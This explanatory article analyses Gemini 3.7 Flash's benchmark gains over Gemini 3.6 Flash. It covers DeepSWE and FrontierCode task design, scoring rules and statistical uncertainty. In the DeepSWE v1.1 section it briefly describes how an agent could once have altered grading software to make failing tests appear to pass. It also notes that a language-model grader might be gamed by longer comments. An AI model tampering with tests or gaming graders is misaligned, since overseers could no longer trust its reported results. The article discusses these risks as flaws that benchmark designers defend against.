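# Gemini 3.7 Flash: benchmark gains over Gemini 3.6 Flash

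## The two models and what Google published

Gemini 3.7 Flash is a large language model that Google released on 13 August 2026, 23 days after its predecessor, Gemini 3.6 Flash. Google published its scores on a range of *benchmarks* the same day. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks, scored in a fixed way so that people can compare models. For example, it might contain a hundred programming problems and award one point for every program that passes its tests. The new model scored far higher than the old one on several benchmarks of software engineering, web development and office work. Google charged the same for both and described what it had changed only very briefly. Newer models have since overtaken both, so the scores reflect the state of the field in August 2026.

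### The Flash line

Google sells its Gemini models in tiers. The Pro models are meant for the hardest reasoning, the Flash-Lite models for high-volume work at low cost, and Flash is between them. Google's July 2026 announcement, *Introducing Gemini 3.6 Flash, 3.5 Flash-Lite, and 3.5 Flash Cyber*, pitches the Flash series to developers who run many *agents*. An agent is a model that uses tools to work through a task in many steps. Given a bug report, for instance, it opens the relevant files, changes the code, runs the tests and tries again if they fail.

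Agent work uses many *tokens*, the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes and that its maker charges for. A short word is often one token, while a longer one such as "unbelievable" may be three. Because an agent may reread the same files at many steps, a modest difference in price per token can decide whether a company can afford to run it. This is why there is interest in a middle tier that does agent work well.

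The releases came quickly. Google's log of changes to the Gemini API, the interface through which outside software calls the models, has Gemini 3 Flash appearing as a preview on 17 December 2025 and these versions after it:

| Model | Release date (2026) |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 19 May |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 21 July |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 13 August |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 2 September |

Google presented 3.6 Flash largely as a more efficient 3.5 Flash that needed fewer tokens and steps for the same work. In August, Google's *Introducing Gemini 3.7 Flash* instead called the new version "our most intelligent workhorse model yet for coding and agents" and said it puts more effort into planning and tool use. More effort usually means more tokens, so part of the improvement may come from longer runs.

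Google released no new Pro model alongside these releases. Axios' *Google updates Gemini with faster Flash model* (2026) noted on launch day that Google had promised a Gemini 3.5 Pro but still not delivered it. The newest Pro model available to outside developers was Gemini 3.1 Pro, a preview from February. Google's visible progress in those months was in its middle tier.

Gemini 3.7 Flash was the latest of its line for only 20 days. On 8 October Google removed it from the menu of its developer studio and began sending all API requests for 3.7 Flash to 3.8 Flash, so anyone who tries to check the August scores through the Gemini API now gets answers from the newer model. On the same day, Google made the older 3.6 Flash the replacement for 3.5 Flash, though Google Cloud's *Gemini 3.6 Flash* lists 19 November as its retirement date on the company's platform for businesses. Google released Gemini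 4 Argon, its most capable model, on 13 October. On 12 November, Kavukcuoglu (2026), in *Introducing Gemini 4 Hydrogen*, announced a fast and cheap model for agents, which is roughly the job Flash used to do.

### What changed between 3.6 and 3.7

The main source for the new model is its *model card*, the document in which a developer describes a model, its test results, its limits and its safety findings. Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, published the card as *Gemini 3.7 Flash* (2026). It states in one line that 3.7 Flash "is based on Gemini 3.6 Flash" and describes the improvement only as "algorithmic improvements to its core reasoning foundation". For architecture, training data, hardware and software, it refers the reader to the 3.6 Flash card.

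The current version of the card also mentions "agentic video understanding", in which the model moves around a long video and requests the frames or transcript it needs. Google also enabled this feature for 3.6 Flash on 1 September, so it is not a difference between the two models.

Much else stayed the same. According to Google Cloud's *Developer's guide to Gemini 3.7 Flash*, both models accept up to 1,048,576 tokens of input and write up to 65,536 tokens of output. Both take text, images, audio and video. The models differ slightly in their options for *thinking level*, the setting for how much a model reasons before it answers. A developer might choose low for looking up a date in a transcript and high for a question that takes many steps of reasoning. Both models offer low, medium and high, with medium as the default, and 3.6 Flash also offers minimal. Google's *Gemini 3 developer guide*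 describes the levels as relative allowances, not guaranteed numbers of tokens. The two models may therefore do different amounts of reasoning when set to high.

For how 3.7 Flash works, its model card refers back to Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.6 Flash* (2026), which refers to *Gemini 3.5 Flash* (2026), then *Gemini 3 Flash Model Card* (2025) and finally *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (November 2025). *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* describes Gemini 3 Pro as a sparse mixture-of-experts transformer. Transformers are the type of neural network behind most current language models. In this variant, the network contains many sub-networks ("experts") and passes each token through only a few of them, so the whole can be very large without each token requiring the computation of the full network. The card lists the training data in broad terms, starting with web documents, code, images, audio and video, followed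 by examples of instructions, human preferences and problems for reinforcement learning, a method that rewards a model for good results.

It is hard to tell how much of this still holds for 3.7 Flash. Gemini 3 Pro's knowledge ends in January 2025. Google DeepMind gives March 2026 as the cutoff for both 3.6 and 3.7 Flash, but warns that 3.7's knowledge may still stop at January 2025 in some domains. So Google trained on newer material at some point, and none of the cards describes it.

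The phrase "based on" is also ambiguous. It could mean that Google trained the finished 3.6 Flash further. But Google DeepMind also describes Gemini 3 Flash as based on Gemini 3 Pro, and the phrase seems unlikely to mean further training there, because Gemini 3 Flash is the later model but the less capable one. SiliconANGLE's *Google launches Gemini 3.7 Flash for coding, AI agent projects* (2026) noted that the card has no information about how Google trained the model, and that developers often make their smaller models by distillation, which means training them on a stronger model's outputs. It is unknown whether Google did so for 3.7 Flash.

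Google reported large gains for Gemini 3.7 Flash but left out many details about the model. It did not disclose the number of parameters (the adjustable values that make up a network), the amount of computing power, the training method, or any data used for 3.7 but not 3.6. It also did not say what the algorithmic improvements were.

A plausible guess is that most of the change came from extra training late in the process, with reinforcement learning on coding and tool use. This fits the shared knowledge cutoff, the 23 days between releases, and the kinds of task on which the model improved. The short interval is weaker evidence than it looks, though, because Google may have started work on 3.7 Flash long before it released 3.6 Flash.

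### The headline scores

A model needs a *harness* to open files or run commands. The harness is the program that gives the model instructions and tools and runs it through a task. For example, Terminus 2 is the default harness for Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line work. The same model can get a different score with a different harness.

*Pass@1* is the share of single attempts that succeed, often averaged over several runs. If a model attempts a hundred tasks five times and solves 62, 66, 65, 64 and 68 of them, its pass@1 is 65%. According to Google's *Model Evaluation* (2026), the methods sheet released with 3.5 Flash in May, Gemini scores are pass@1 unless a note specifies otherwise, and the company averages several trials on the smaller benchmarks. Its "single attempt" setting excludes running the model many times in parallel and keeping the most common answer, which would generally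 raise the score.

The August announcement leads with five comparisons between 3.6 and 3.7 Flash. One concerns the reading of complex PDF documents. The other four are the headline gains in coding and business work, here with the figures from the model card (the announcement has 49.0% for 3.6 Flash on DeepSWE):

| Benchmark | Kind of work | 3.6 Flash | 3.7 Flash | Gain | Relative gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
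| DeepSWE v1.1 | Long software engineering tasks | 48.6% | 65.3% | 16.7 points | 34% |
| FrontierCode 1.1 Main | Code of production quality | 34.4% | 43.6% | 9.2 points | 27% |
| Code Arena | Web development | 1538 Elo | 1588 Elo | 50 Elo | does not apply |
| AutomationBench | Business workflows | 17.0% | 30.4% | 13.4 points | 79% |

It is tempting to ask which of these gains is the largest. The question has no good answer.

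The gains on the three benchmarks scored in percentages can be measured in points or in relative terms. A gain in *percentage points* is the difference between the two scores, so a rise from 49% to 65% is 16 points, or 16 more successful tasks out of every hundred. DeepSWE has the largest gain in points, followed by AutomationBench. A relative gain divides that difference by the old score, which shows how much more finished work a company can expect from the same number of attempts if its own tasks resemble those in the test. AutomationBench has by far the largest relative gain, mainly because 3.6 Flash scored so low on it. Someone who cares most about failures might prefer a third measure, the fall in the share of tasks that go wrong. On AutomationBench, that share fell from 83.0% to 69.6%, a more modest improvement of about a sixth.

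Agreeing on one of these measures would not be enough either, because the size of a gain depends on the test as well as the model. Suppose a new model can solve everything the old one could, plus some slightly harder problems. Its score would rise by 20 points on a hundred-problem benchmark that included twenty of those harder problems, but by only 3 points if the benchmark included three, even though the model had improved by the same amount. Nobody has calibrated DeepSWE and AutomationBench against each other to account for this, so the difference between a gain of 16.7 points on one and 13.4 on the other means very little.

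Code Arena works on another principle altogether. People compare what two models have built and vote for the one they prefer, and the votes yield an *Elo score*, a type of rating that comes from chess. Only the gap between two ratings has a meaning. On the usual Elo scale, a model that is *d* points ahead should win a share of the comparisons equal to

1 / (1 + 10^(−*d*/400)).

A 50-point lead corresponds to an expected win rate of about 57%, compared with 50% for two equal models. A percentage gain in rating is meaningless because the scale's zero is arbitrary. Dividing 1588 by 1538 gives an improvement of 3.3%, but adding 1,000 to every model's rating would reduce that to 2.0% without changing any expected win rate.

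The 57% isn't comparable to the percentages from the other tests, because it measures how often people preferred one model's web pages to another's. A model can win 57% of votes when both models' pages work perfectly and people slightly prefer the look of its pages, or when both sets are broken and its pages are less broken. DeepSWE and AutomationBench measure whether a model completes tasks, regardless of how another model does.

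A fairer way to judge a gain is to compare it with other models' scores on the same benchmark. Google's table allows this to some extent, with columns for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra and Meta's Muse Spark 1.2. Like Flash, Sonnet and Terra are *mid-priced models*, which their makers price below their most expensive ones and intend for high-volume use. Muse Spark has scores in only 6 of the 20 rows. In July, Google compared 3.6 Flash with Claude Sonnet 5, OpenAI's cheaper GPT-5.6 Luna and SpaceXAI's Grok 4.5, so Claude Sonnet 5 is the only outside model in both tables.

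## Long software tasks: DeepSWE v1.1

The largest of these gains in percentage points, from 48.6% to 65.3%, was on DeepSWE, a benchmark of long programming tasks from the startup Datacurve. Datacurve released it in May 2026 because it thought the tasks in popular coding tests were too small to tell strong models apart. By Datacurve's count, the reference solutions for DeepSWE average 668 lines, compared with 120 for the code changes in SWE-Bench Pro, one of the popular tests.

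### One task from start to finish

Every DeepSWE task takes place in the *repository* of a real open-source project, a folder that holds the code and a history of its changes. Each saved step in that history is a *commit*. One of the repositories is etree, a library for handling XML, a text format for structured data. According to the June edition of Datacurve's leaderboard page, *DeepSWE Benchmark updated with GLM 5.2 and updated results for other models* (2026), the agent must add functions to etree that find the differences between two XML documents, apply or undo those differences, and merge two edited versions of the same original.

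The agent starts in a *container*, an isolated environment that behaves like a separate computer. This one holds etree as it was at a particular commit, without any later history. The agent receives a short description of the new feature. It can read, edit and run the code, but it has no internet access and nobody answers its questions. It can't see the tests that will decide whether it has succeeded, or the reference solution, which is included so reviewers can check the task.

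When the agent has finished, it commits its changes. According to Datacurve's *DeepSWE*, the dataset's documentation, a script then turns the commits into a *patch* (a list of the lines added and removed) and applies it to a clean copy of the repository in a second container. The *verifier*, the grading program, then runs the tests there. Anything the agent didn't commit, such as an extra package it installed, has no effect on the result.

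*The DeepSWE Scenario Catalog*, an unofficial guide to the tasks, describes two groups of tests that the verifier runs. The first group is the project's existing tests, which check whether the agent has broken something that used to work. The second consists of new tests that the task's author wrote for the requested feature. In the etree task, one of these might compare two small documents, apply the differences to the first and check that the result equals the second. The tests check the code's behavior, not its implementation, so an agent can pass with a solution quite unlike the reference.

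A task counts as solved only if every test in both groups passes. The median task has 38 checks in its new tests, and an agent that passes only 37 of them scores zero on the task. The verifier records the fraction passed, but the headline score doesn't include it.

This strictness can turn a small improvement in reliability into a large gain in score. If a model has a 98% chance of passing each of 38 independent checks, it will pass all of them 46% of the time (0.98^38 ≈ 0.46). At 99% per check, it will pass all of them 68% of the time. Real checks aren't independent, since one bad mistake can fail dozens at once. Still, the rise from 49% to 65% may come mostly from 3.7 Flash making fewer slips, rather than from it doing kinds of work that 3.6 Flash could not.

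### How Datacurve built the test

DeepSWE has 113 tasks from 91 repositories in TypeScript, Go, Python, JavaScript and Rust. At least 69 of the repositories must therefore supply only one task each, so knowing a single project well can't raise a model's score by much. The prompts are about half as long as those in SWE-Bench Pro, but the solutions need 5.5 times as much code, so the agent has to work out what the prompt leaves out by reading the project.

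Many older coding benchmarks remove a fix from a project's history and ask the model to supply it again, but the model may have seen the original fix during training. Datacurve wrote its tasks from scratch and never contributed the solutions to the projects, which "limits training contamination", according to Epoch AI, a research group that republishes the scores. In *Auditing DeepSWE*, an independent review of the first version, Kim (2026) checked this for one task and found no trace of the requested feature in the project's code or discussions. Kim called the result consistent with Datacurve's claim but not enough to establish it for all 113 tasks.

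The protection also weakened when Datacurve released the benchmark, because it published the tests and reference solutions with the tasks. Gemini 3.7 Flash came out eleven weeks later. Its March knowledge cutoff is earlier than the benchmark, but the last stages of training could still have included newer programming problems. This concern applies to any public benchmark and isn't evidence that Google trained on this one.

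Datacurve runs every model on its leaderboard through the same harness, mini-swe-agent, so that score differences come from the models rather than the software around them. But a model may do better in a harness built for it, such as Google's gemini-cli. Datacurve claimed at launch that mini-swe-agent "matches or beats every native harness at comparable token cost". Kim objected that this claim was based on ten tasks with one run each. With so few runs, solving five tasks with one harness and six with the other could easily be luck.

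Each configuration (a model at one reasoning-effort setting) attempts the whole set four times, so each pass@1 score is based on 452 attempts. Datacurve leaves out attempts that failed because of a provider fault. Epoch AI notes that an attempt also fails if the agent runs out of time or exceeds the amount of text the model can handle. A model can therefore gain by finishing more often as well as by writing better code. In July, Google gave "reduced execution loops", in which an agent repeats the same steps without making progress, as one reason 3.6 Flash did better than 3.5 Flash.

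Whether the agent tests its own work may also matter, because testing can reveal mistakes while there is still time to fix them. DeepSWE's prompts neither ask for tests nor discourage them. In a talk published by the conference organiser AI Engineer (2026), Datacurve's James Shi reported that GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 wrote their own tests in most attempts, and that Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro did so much less often. More frequent testing would be an obvious improvement for Google to make, and it would fit the company's description of 3.7 Flash as putting more effort into planning and tool use. But Shi's observations concern older models, so it is only a guess that testing contributed to the gain.

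### The gain in tasks

Flash models have improved quickly on DeepSWE. Gemini 3 Flash scored 5% on the first leaderboard, which *DeepSWE Measuring frontier coding agents* reproduces. LLM Reference's *DeepSWE 1.1*, which collects scores from many sources, lists Gemini 3.8 Flash at 73.8% in September.

| Model | Version of DeepSWE | Score | Published by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | v1 | 5% | Datacurve |
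| Gemini 3.5 Flash | v1 | 28% | Datacurve |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | v1.1 | 37% | Datacurve |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | v1.1 | 48.6% | Google |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | v1.1 | 65.3% | Google |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | v1.1 | 73.8% | Datacurve |

On average, Gemini 3.6 Flash solved 48.6% of the 113 tasks, or about 55, and 3.7 Flash solved 65.3%, or about 74, a gain of about 19 tasks in a typical run. Because these are averages, 3.7 Flash may solve some tasks every time and others only in some runs. The gain from 3.5 to 3.6 Flash was about 13 tasks.

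Datacurve ran 3.5 Flash at the medium thinking level, whereas LLM Reference lists 3.7 Flash's 65.3% as a result at high. On the same version of the benchmark, GPT-5.5 scored 54% at medium effort and 67% at its highest setting, and Claude Opus 4.8 went from 49% to 59%. The 28-point rise from 3.5 to 3.7 Flash may therefore be due partly to a better model and partly to the higher thinking level.

### How much of the gain could be chance

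With only 113 tasks, some of the difference between two models may depend on which tasks Datacurve happened to write. The *standard error* measures how far a score would typically stray for this reason if someone drew a new set of similar tasks. For a model that solves a share *p* of *n* independent tasks, it is

√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*).

This gives standard errors of about 4.5 points for 3.7 Flash and 4.7 for 3.6 Flash. The standard error of the difference is the square root of the sum of their squares, or about 6.5 points. The gain of 16.7 points is therefore about 2.6 standard errors. If the models were equally good, a difference that large in either direction would appear about one time in a hundred.

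So there is little doubt that 3.7 Flash is better at this kind of task, but the size of the improvement is far less certain. The 95% confidence interval, about two standard errors each way, runs from roughly 4 to 29 points. Someone who expects the model to finish 17 more of every hundred tasks could see a smaller gain, even if their tasks are much like Datacurve's and Google made no mistake.

The calculation treats each task as if the model had attempted it once. Repeated runs make the score steadier because they can average out differences between the model's attempts at the same task, but they don't reduce the noise that comes from the choice of the 113 tasks.

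If 3.7 Flash always solved 74 of the tasks and never solved the other 39, more runs would add no information and its standard error would stay at 4.5 points. If it had the same 65% chance of solving every task, four runs per task would be as informative as one run on four times as many tasks, and the standard error would halve to 2.2 points. The actual standard error is probably between these two values, so 6.5 points is a cautious estimate of the standard error for the difference between the two models' scores.

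The interval Datacurve prints next to each score on its leaderboard covers only the noise between runs. For 3.5 Flash on v1.1, it is 37% ± 2%. This is suitable for judging how 3.5 Flash does on these 113 tasks, but much too narrow for predicting how it would do on other software projects. An interval that accounted for the choice of tasks could be as wide as ±9 points.

There is a way to learn more from the same tasks. The calculation above compares the two models as if each had faced its own separate set, when in fact they attempted the same one. A task that is very hard for one model is usually hard for the other too. Comparing them task by task, which statisticians call pairing, cancels this shared difficulty. If *b* is the share of tasks that only the new model solves and *c* the share that only the old one solves, the gain is *b* − *c* and its standard error is

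√((*b* + *c* − (*b* − *c*)²)/*n*).

Only the tasks on which the models differ add to the uncertainty. Here are three ways in which 3.7 Flash could have come out 19 tasks ahead, with one run for each model:

| Solved only by 3.7 Flash | Solved only by 3.6 Flash | Standard error | Gain in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 38 tasks | 19 tasks | 6.5 points | 2.6 |
| 24 tasks | 5 tasks | 4.5 points | 3.7 |
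| 19 tasks | 0 tasks | 3.5 points | 4.8 |

The unpaired calculation assumes the first row, in which 3.7 Flash would have failed 19 tasks that 3.6 Flash solved, about a third of 3.6 Flash's successes. That seems unlikely for a model based on 3.6 Flash, and something like the second row is more believable.

Data from other models also suggest that pairing would help. Stanford AIMS Lab's *DeepSWE*, an entry in a database of benchmark results, covers more than 36,000 results from 68 test subjects. The lab fitted a Rasch model, a statistical model from educational testing that gives each subject one number for ability and each task one for difficulty. When the model was tested on pairs of one success and one failure left out of the fitting, it gave the success the higher predicted chance of success about 85% of the time. Some of that accuracy comes from large differences in ability between subjects,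 but it would be hard to reach unless tasks also had a fairly stable order of difficulty.

The lab has released its results for each task, so anyone can make paired comparisons between the models it covers. Google published only totals for 3.6 and 3.7 Flash.

### What version 1.1 changed

Both of Google's scores are for version 1.1, which Datacurve released in June. The tasks are the same as in the first version, but they are run and graded differently. *DeepSWE v1.1* (2026), the company's announcement, describes the main change as moving grading to a second, clean container. Previously, grading took place in the environment where the agent had worked, so an agent could in principle have altered the testing software to make failing tests appear to pass. The new verifier also records each test by name, so a test that disappears counts against the agent.

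Datacurve also changed how the agent sees the project's history. In the first version, the repository was in a detached state, in which new commits belong to no named line of development. In v1.1, the agent starts on the project's main branch, as a human developer normally would, and can't see later commits. Previously, if a project had later added a similar feature, an agent might have found the code in the history and copied it. Datacurve searched the projects as they stood on 5 June and found no such case, so this kind of copying probably didn't affect the older scores.

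Last, Datacurve repaired individual tasks. Some had "dependency drift", meaning that a change in outside software the project relies on had broken something. Others had flaky tests, which can pass on one run and fail on the next with the same code.

*DeepSWE v1.1* compares ten configurations on both versions of the benchmark. Nine of them changed by an average of 2.6 points in either direction, and the increases and decreases nearly cancel out. The tenth, Gemini 3.5 Flash at medium thinking, rose from 28% to 37%, or by about ten tasks, though the model was the same.

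Random variation between runs is unlikely to explain a rise this large. Datacurve's intervals for the two scores are ±4 and ±2 points, which combine to about ±4.5, and the rise was twice that. Perhaps 3.5 Flash handled the repository's unusual state badly and did better once it could work on an ordinary branch. Or faulty tests may have rejected its correct solutions until the tasks were repaired, although other models would then probably have gained more than they did. The published averages aren't enough to tell which explanation is right.

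Both scores are for v1.1, so the change of version does not explain the gain from 3.6 to 3.7 Flash. The version change does show that a Flash model's score can change by more than half of that gain when only the test setup changes, so it would be a mistake to credit the models with all 37 points between the 28% from May and 3.7 Flash's 65.3%.

### Four answers that failed their own tests

A benchmark can also be wrong about what counts as a correct answer. In the audit of the first version, dated 31 May, Kim took the reference solution for each task and ran the verifier on it. A reference solution should always pass. On the first try all 113 failed, which pointed to a fault in Kim's own setup, and the cause turned out to be a missing piece of software. After Kim fixed this, all but four passed:

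- langchain-request-coalescing
- narwhals-rolling-window-suite
- prometheus-transactional-reload-status
- skrub-duration-encoding

Kim reran each of these on its own, in case the machine had been overloaded, and they still failed. The audit did not determine whether the cause was a broken task, a flaky test, or a change in outside software since Datacurve built the environment.

Two weeks later, Datacurve said it had fixed drift and flaky tests in "some tasks", but its announcement does not name them, so it is unclear whether these four were repaired. Anyone can find out by repeating Kim's check on v1.1. The check took under an hour and cost less than a dollar on the first version.

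Even if all four are still broken, they have little effect on the comparison between the two Gemini models. If no solution can pass them, both models fail all four, and their scores on the other 109 tasks are about 50.4% and 67.7%. The gain grows slightly, to 17.3 points. Broken tasks like these lower every model's score, and these four limit the highest possible score to about 96%.

Kim's method would miss other faults. A test that is too lenient passes bad solutions as well as the reference, and one that is too strict may pass the reference but reject an equally good alternative. To find these faults, a person has to read the agents' patches and judge whether the verifier was right. Datacurve audited SWE-Bench Pro's verifiers this way and reported many wrong verdicts. It has published the agents' DeepSWE attempts, so outsiders can audit its DeepSWE verifiers in the same way.

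### Whether Datacurve tested 3.7 Flash

Indirect evidence suggests that Datacurve has not published its own score for Gemini 3.7 Flash. LLM Reference credits its figure for 3.8 Flash to Datacurve's leaderboard of 22 September and lists the harness and number of runs. Its 65.3% entry for 3.7 Flash lists no evaluator or harness and carries the date of Google's launch. Datacurve probably moved on to 3.8 Flash because it followed so soon. Since Google's redirect in October, nobody has been able to test 3.7 Flash through the API.

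Datacurve, an outside tester, measured a score of 73.8% for 3.8 Flash. This makes Google's mid-sixties figure for 3.7 Flash more plausible, because it falls between the scores for 3.6 Flash and 3.8 Flash. But Datacurve's result doesn't replicate Google's, and a true score of 60% for 3.7 Flash would fit almost as well.

A leaderboard entry would also have included the cost and length of the runs. In June, 3.5 Flash averaged 276,000 output tokens, 86 steps and $7.34 per task. GPT-5.5 at its highest effort cost about the same but solved far more tasks and used only 46,000 tokens. Google reported in July that 3.6 Flash used up to 65% fewer output tokens than 3.5 Flash on DeepSWE, which would mean an average of about 97,000 if the full reduction applied to Datacurve's figure. Google DeepMind published the score for 3.7 Flash without a token count. If the new model used 100,000 tokens per task,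 nearly all of the gain would have come from using about the same number of tokens more effectively, while a figure of 250,000 would mean that most of the token savings Google announced three weeks earlier had been lost.

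## Code a maintainer would accept: FrontierCode 1.1 Main

DeepSWE's hidden tests can show that a program behaves correctly, but software teams often reject working code, for example because it duplicates something the project already has or changes files unrelated to the request. FrontierCode, a benchmark from Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin, penalizes these faults. Gemini 3.7 Flash scored 43.6% on FrontierCode's Main set, up from 34.4% for 3.6 Flash, and Google cited this as evidence of progress in "generating production-ready code".

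The *maintainers* of an open-source project review each proposed change, called a *pull request*, and decide whether to *merge* it into the project. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026), the post that launched the benchmark in June, sets the standard as whether the maintainer would merge what the agent wrote. The post cites experiments by METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, in which models with high scores on older benchmarks often produced patches that maintainers wouldn't accept.

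### How Cognition built the tasks

More than 20 maintainers wrote tasks for their own projects, which span 36 repositories, and spent over 40 hours on each task. The full set of 150 tasks is called Extended. Main is the hardest 100 of these, and Diamond is the hardest 50.

The agent receives a short description of the task and the project's guidelines for testing, formatting and style. The descriptions are about a third as long as those in SWE-Bench Pro, and the agent has to infer the rest from the code, as a human contributor would. The patches are smaller than DeepSWE's. Lu and colleagues made the tasks hard by setting a higher standard for an acceptable patch rather than by requiring more code.

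Before a task enters the benchmark, its author tries to get a deliberately wrong or incomplete solution past the grader, then checks that the grader accepts a valid solution that differs from the reference. Devin also looks for loopholes in the grading. The author must also write four solutions of different quality, aimed at scores from 0 to 100%, to show that the grading distinguishes between them. A Cognition researcher reviews every task.

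Lu and colleagues credit this work with a false positive rate 81% lower than SWE-Bench Pro's, where a false positive is a wrong solution that the grader accepts. Elsewhere in the same post, the 81% refers to all misclassifications, including correct solutions that the grader rejects, and the comparison is with "other leading benchmarks". These are different claims, and outsiders can't check either because Cognition keeps the tasks private. Keeping them private makes it harder for developers to train on the tasks, but it also prevents outsiders from repeating Kim's check of the reference solutions on FrontierCode.

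### How the grader checks a patch

Take an invented task. A calendar program crashes when a user asks it to print a month with no events, and the agent must fix the crash and add a test for it. The grader could put the patch through five kinds of check:

1. **Injected tests.** The grader copies hidden tests into the repository, runs them and removes them again. One of them might ask for an empty month and check that the program prints a blank page.
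2. **Build and style commands.** The grader runs the project's own commands for building the program, running its existing tests and checking its formatting. Each must finish without reporting an error.
3. **The agent's own tests, run on the old code.** These must fail. If the agent's new test passes on the version that still crashes, it doesn't detect the bug.
4. **Limits on scope.** The grader checks which files the patch changes and how many lines it adds. In some tasks, a language model also checks that the changes stay within a particular part of a file, such as a single function.
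5. **A review by a language model.** The model reads the patch with a written instruction from the task's author, such as to check whether the patch uses the project's existing date functions, and gives it a score. The patch meets the criterion if the score reaches a threshold.

Injected tests can fail correct patches when a task has many valid solutions. For example, a hidden test might call a function `print_month` when the agent has sensibly named it `show_month`. Lu and colleagues address this with mutagent, a tool that uses a language model to edit the tests (or the program) to fit the agent's choices before the tests run. This removes some unfair failures, but a careless edit could also remove what the test was meant to check.

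The third check is stricter for bug fixes than for new features. A test of a new function will nearly always fail on the old code because the function doesn't exist there yet, so even a poor test can satisfy the check.

### Blockers and the scoring rule

Each criterion is either a *blocker* or a *non-blocker*. A blocker covers a problem that would make the maintainer refuse the patch, such as a failed test, slow performance or a change to the wrong files. A non-blocker covers a matter of quality, such as readability, that wouldn't necessarily stop a merge. The task's author classifies each criterion and gives it a weight.

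A patch that fails any blocker scores zero. Otherwise it passes, and its score is the weighted share of all the criteria that it meets. Cognition runs each model five times on every task and averages the scores.

Suppose the author of the calendar task chose these criteria:

| Criterion | Type | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden tests pass | Blocker | 30 |
| Project builds and existing tests pass | Blocker | 15 |
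| Agent's test fails on the old code | Blocker | 10 |
| Patch changes only the calendar files | Blocker | 10 |
| Patch uses the existing date functions | Non-blocker | 20 |
| Names are clear | Non-blocker | 15 |

A model makes five attempts. The first meets every criterion and scores 100%. The second works but rewrites a date function that already exists, so it scores 80%. The third is excellent except that it also reformats an unrelated file, and it scores zero. The fourth has confusing names and scores 85%, and the fifth fails a hidden test and scores zero. The model's score on the task is

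(100 + 80 + 0 + 85 + 0) / 5 = 53%.

Its *pass rate*, the share of attempts that clear every blocker, is 60%. The maintainer would have merged three of the five patches and refused the other two, so it would be odd to call the task 53% solved.

The score on Main is the average of 100 numbers like this one, so 43.6% doesn't mean that 3.7 Flash solved 43.6 tasks. A model would get 43.6% if that share of its attempts passed with full marks and the rest failed. It would get the same score if 54.5% of its attempts passed and earned 80% on average. In general,

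score = pass rate × average score of the passing patches.

The second factor can't exceed 1, so the pass rate is never lower than the score. At least 218 of 3.7 Flash's 500 attempts must have cleared every blocker. Hyrax (2026) overlooked this when concluding from a 13.4% score on Diamond that maintainers would reject 86.6% of the model's pull requests. The rejection rate could be at most 86.6%, and was probably lower.

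Cognition has published both a score and a pass rate for a few other models. In an X post reproduced by TraeAI, it gave Kimi K3 a score of 58.2% and a pass rate of 63.6% on version 1.1 of Extended, so the model's passing patches averaged about 92%. Another post reproduced by TraeAI lists a score of 53.8% and a pass rate of 57.6% for Claude Sonnet 5 on the original version, which gives an average of about 93%. These averages are less impressive than they seem if blockers count toward the score, as the scoring rule suggests. In the calendar example, a patch that passes the blockers and fails everything else still gets 65%.

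If 3.7 Flash's passing patches on Main also averaged 92%, its pass rate was about 47%. A little over half of its attempts would then have had at least one fault that a maintainer would refuse to merge, so "production-ready" would overstate the quality of its code.

### Working code that fails on style

Lu and colleagues illustrate the benchmark with a task from jsonschema, a C++ project. The program prints warnings in many places, each with its own code for doing so. The agent must write one function, `LOG_WARNING()`, that adds "warning:" to the message and sends it to standard error, the channel programs use to report problems. It must then use that function for every warning in the project.

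The difficulty is in warnings that run over several lines. The maintainer wants the whole message to go through the new function, as in this simplified version:

```cpp
LOG_WARNING() << "This option removes identifiers.\n"
              << "Use it with care.\n";
```

Claude Opus 4.8 consistently sent only the first line through the function and printed the rest directly:

```cpp
LOG_WARNING() << "This option removes identifiers.\n";
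std::cerr << "Use it with care.\n";
```

Both versions print the same text in the same place, so no test of the program's output could distinguish them. But the maintainer made the first form a blocking requirement, so the second version scores zero.

There is a good case for this, because the task is meant to create a single place that controls all warnings. If the maintainer later changes `LOG_WARNING()` to write to a file, the first line of the message will go to the file and the second will still appear on the screen. Opus 4.8's version leaves part of the old problem in place and arguably violates the instruction to use the function for every warning. On this view, the fault is more than a matter of taste, even though it has no effect today.

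The zero is harder to defend, because the instructions don't mention multi-line messages. A reviewer who saw the second version would probably leave a one-sentence comment and have a corrected patch within minutes. FrontierCode has no second round, so this patch gets the same score as one that doesn't compile. In a discussion started by streamer45 on the programmers' forum Hacker News, one participant made a similar point about the whole benchmark, saying that a problem one comment can fix is very different from one the model is stuck on. A team member who goes by swyx replied that interaction is harder to measure and automate, and that Cognition cares most about agents that work without supervision.

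So the blocker seems like a reasonable test of whether a maintainer would merge the patch as it stands, which is what Cognition set out to measure. But it is a poor measure of how much human work a patch would save. A model whose failures were all like this one would be far more useful than one with the same score that failed by producing broken programs.

### Whose judgment the score contains

The task also shows how much a score depends on one maintainer's opinion. Another maintainer might have made the same criterion a non-blocker worth a few points. The Context's *FrontierCode* (2026) describes the approach as closer to human code review than pass rates are, but says it introduces subjectivity. Some commenters in the Hacker News thread doubted that anyone can measure code quality, since programmers don't agree on what it is.

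That objection seems too strong. The tasks don't need a universal definition of quality, because each one uses the standards of a particular project, set by someone who decides which changes to accept. A more serious worry is that the grader may apply those standards incorrectly. According to swyx, a language model judges about 60% of the criteria. The maintainers validated the criteria, but they didn't read the patches that Gemini wrote. If the judging model scores long comments too highly, for example, a new model could gain a few points by writing longer comments.

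### What the 9.2 points could consist of

Because the score multiplies two quantities, the rise from 34.4% to 43.6% could come from more patches clearing the blockers, from better quality among those that did, or from both. Each row of this table is an invented combination that gives exactly the published scores:

| What improved | 3.6 Flash: pass rate × quality | 3.7 Flash: pass rate × quality |
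|---|---|---|
| Only the pass rate | 37.4% × 92% | 47.4% × 92% |
| Both | 40.0% × 86% | 46.4% × 94% |
| Only the quality | 45.9% × 75% | 45.9% × 95% |

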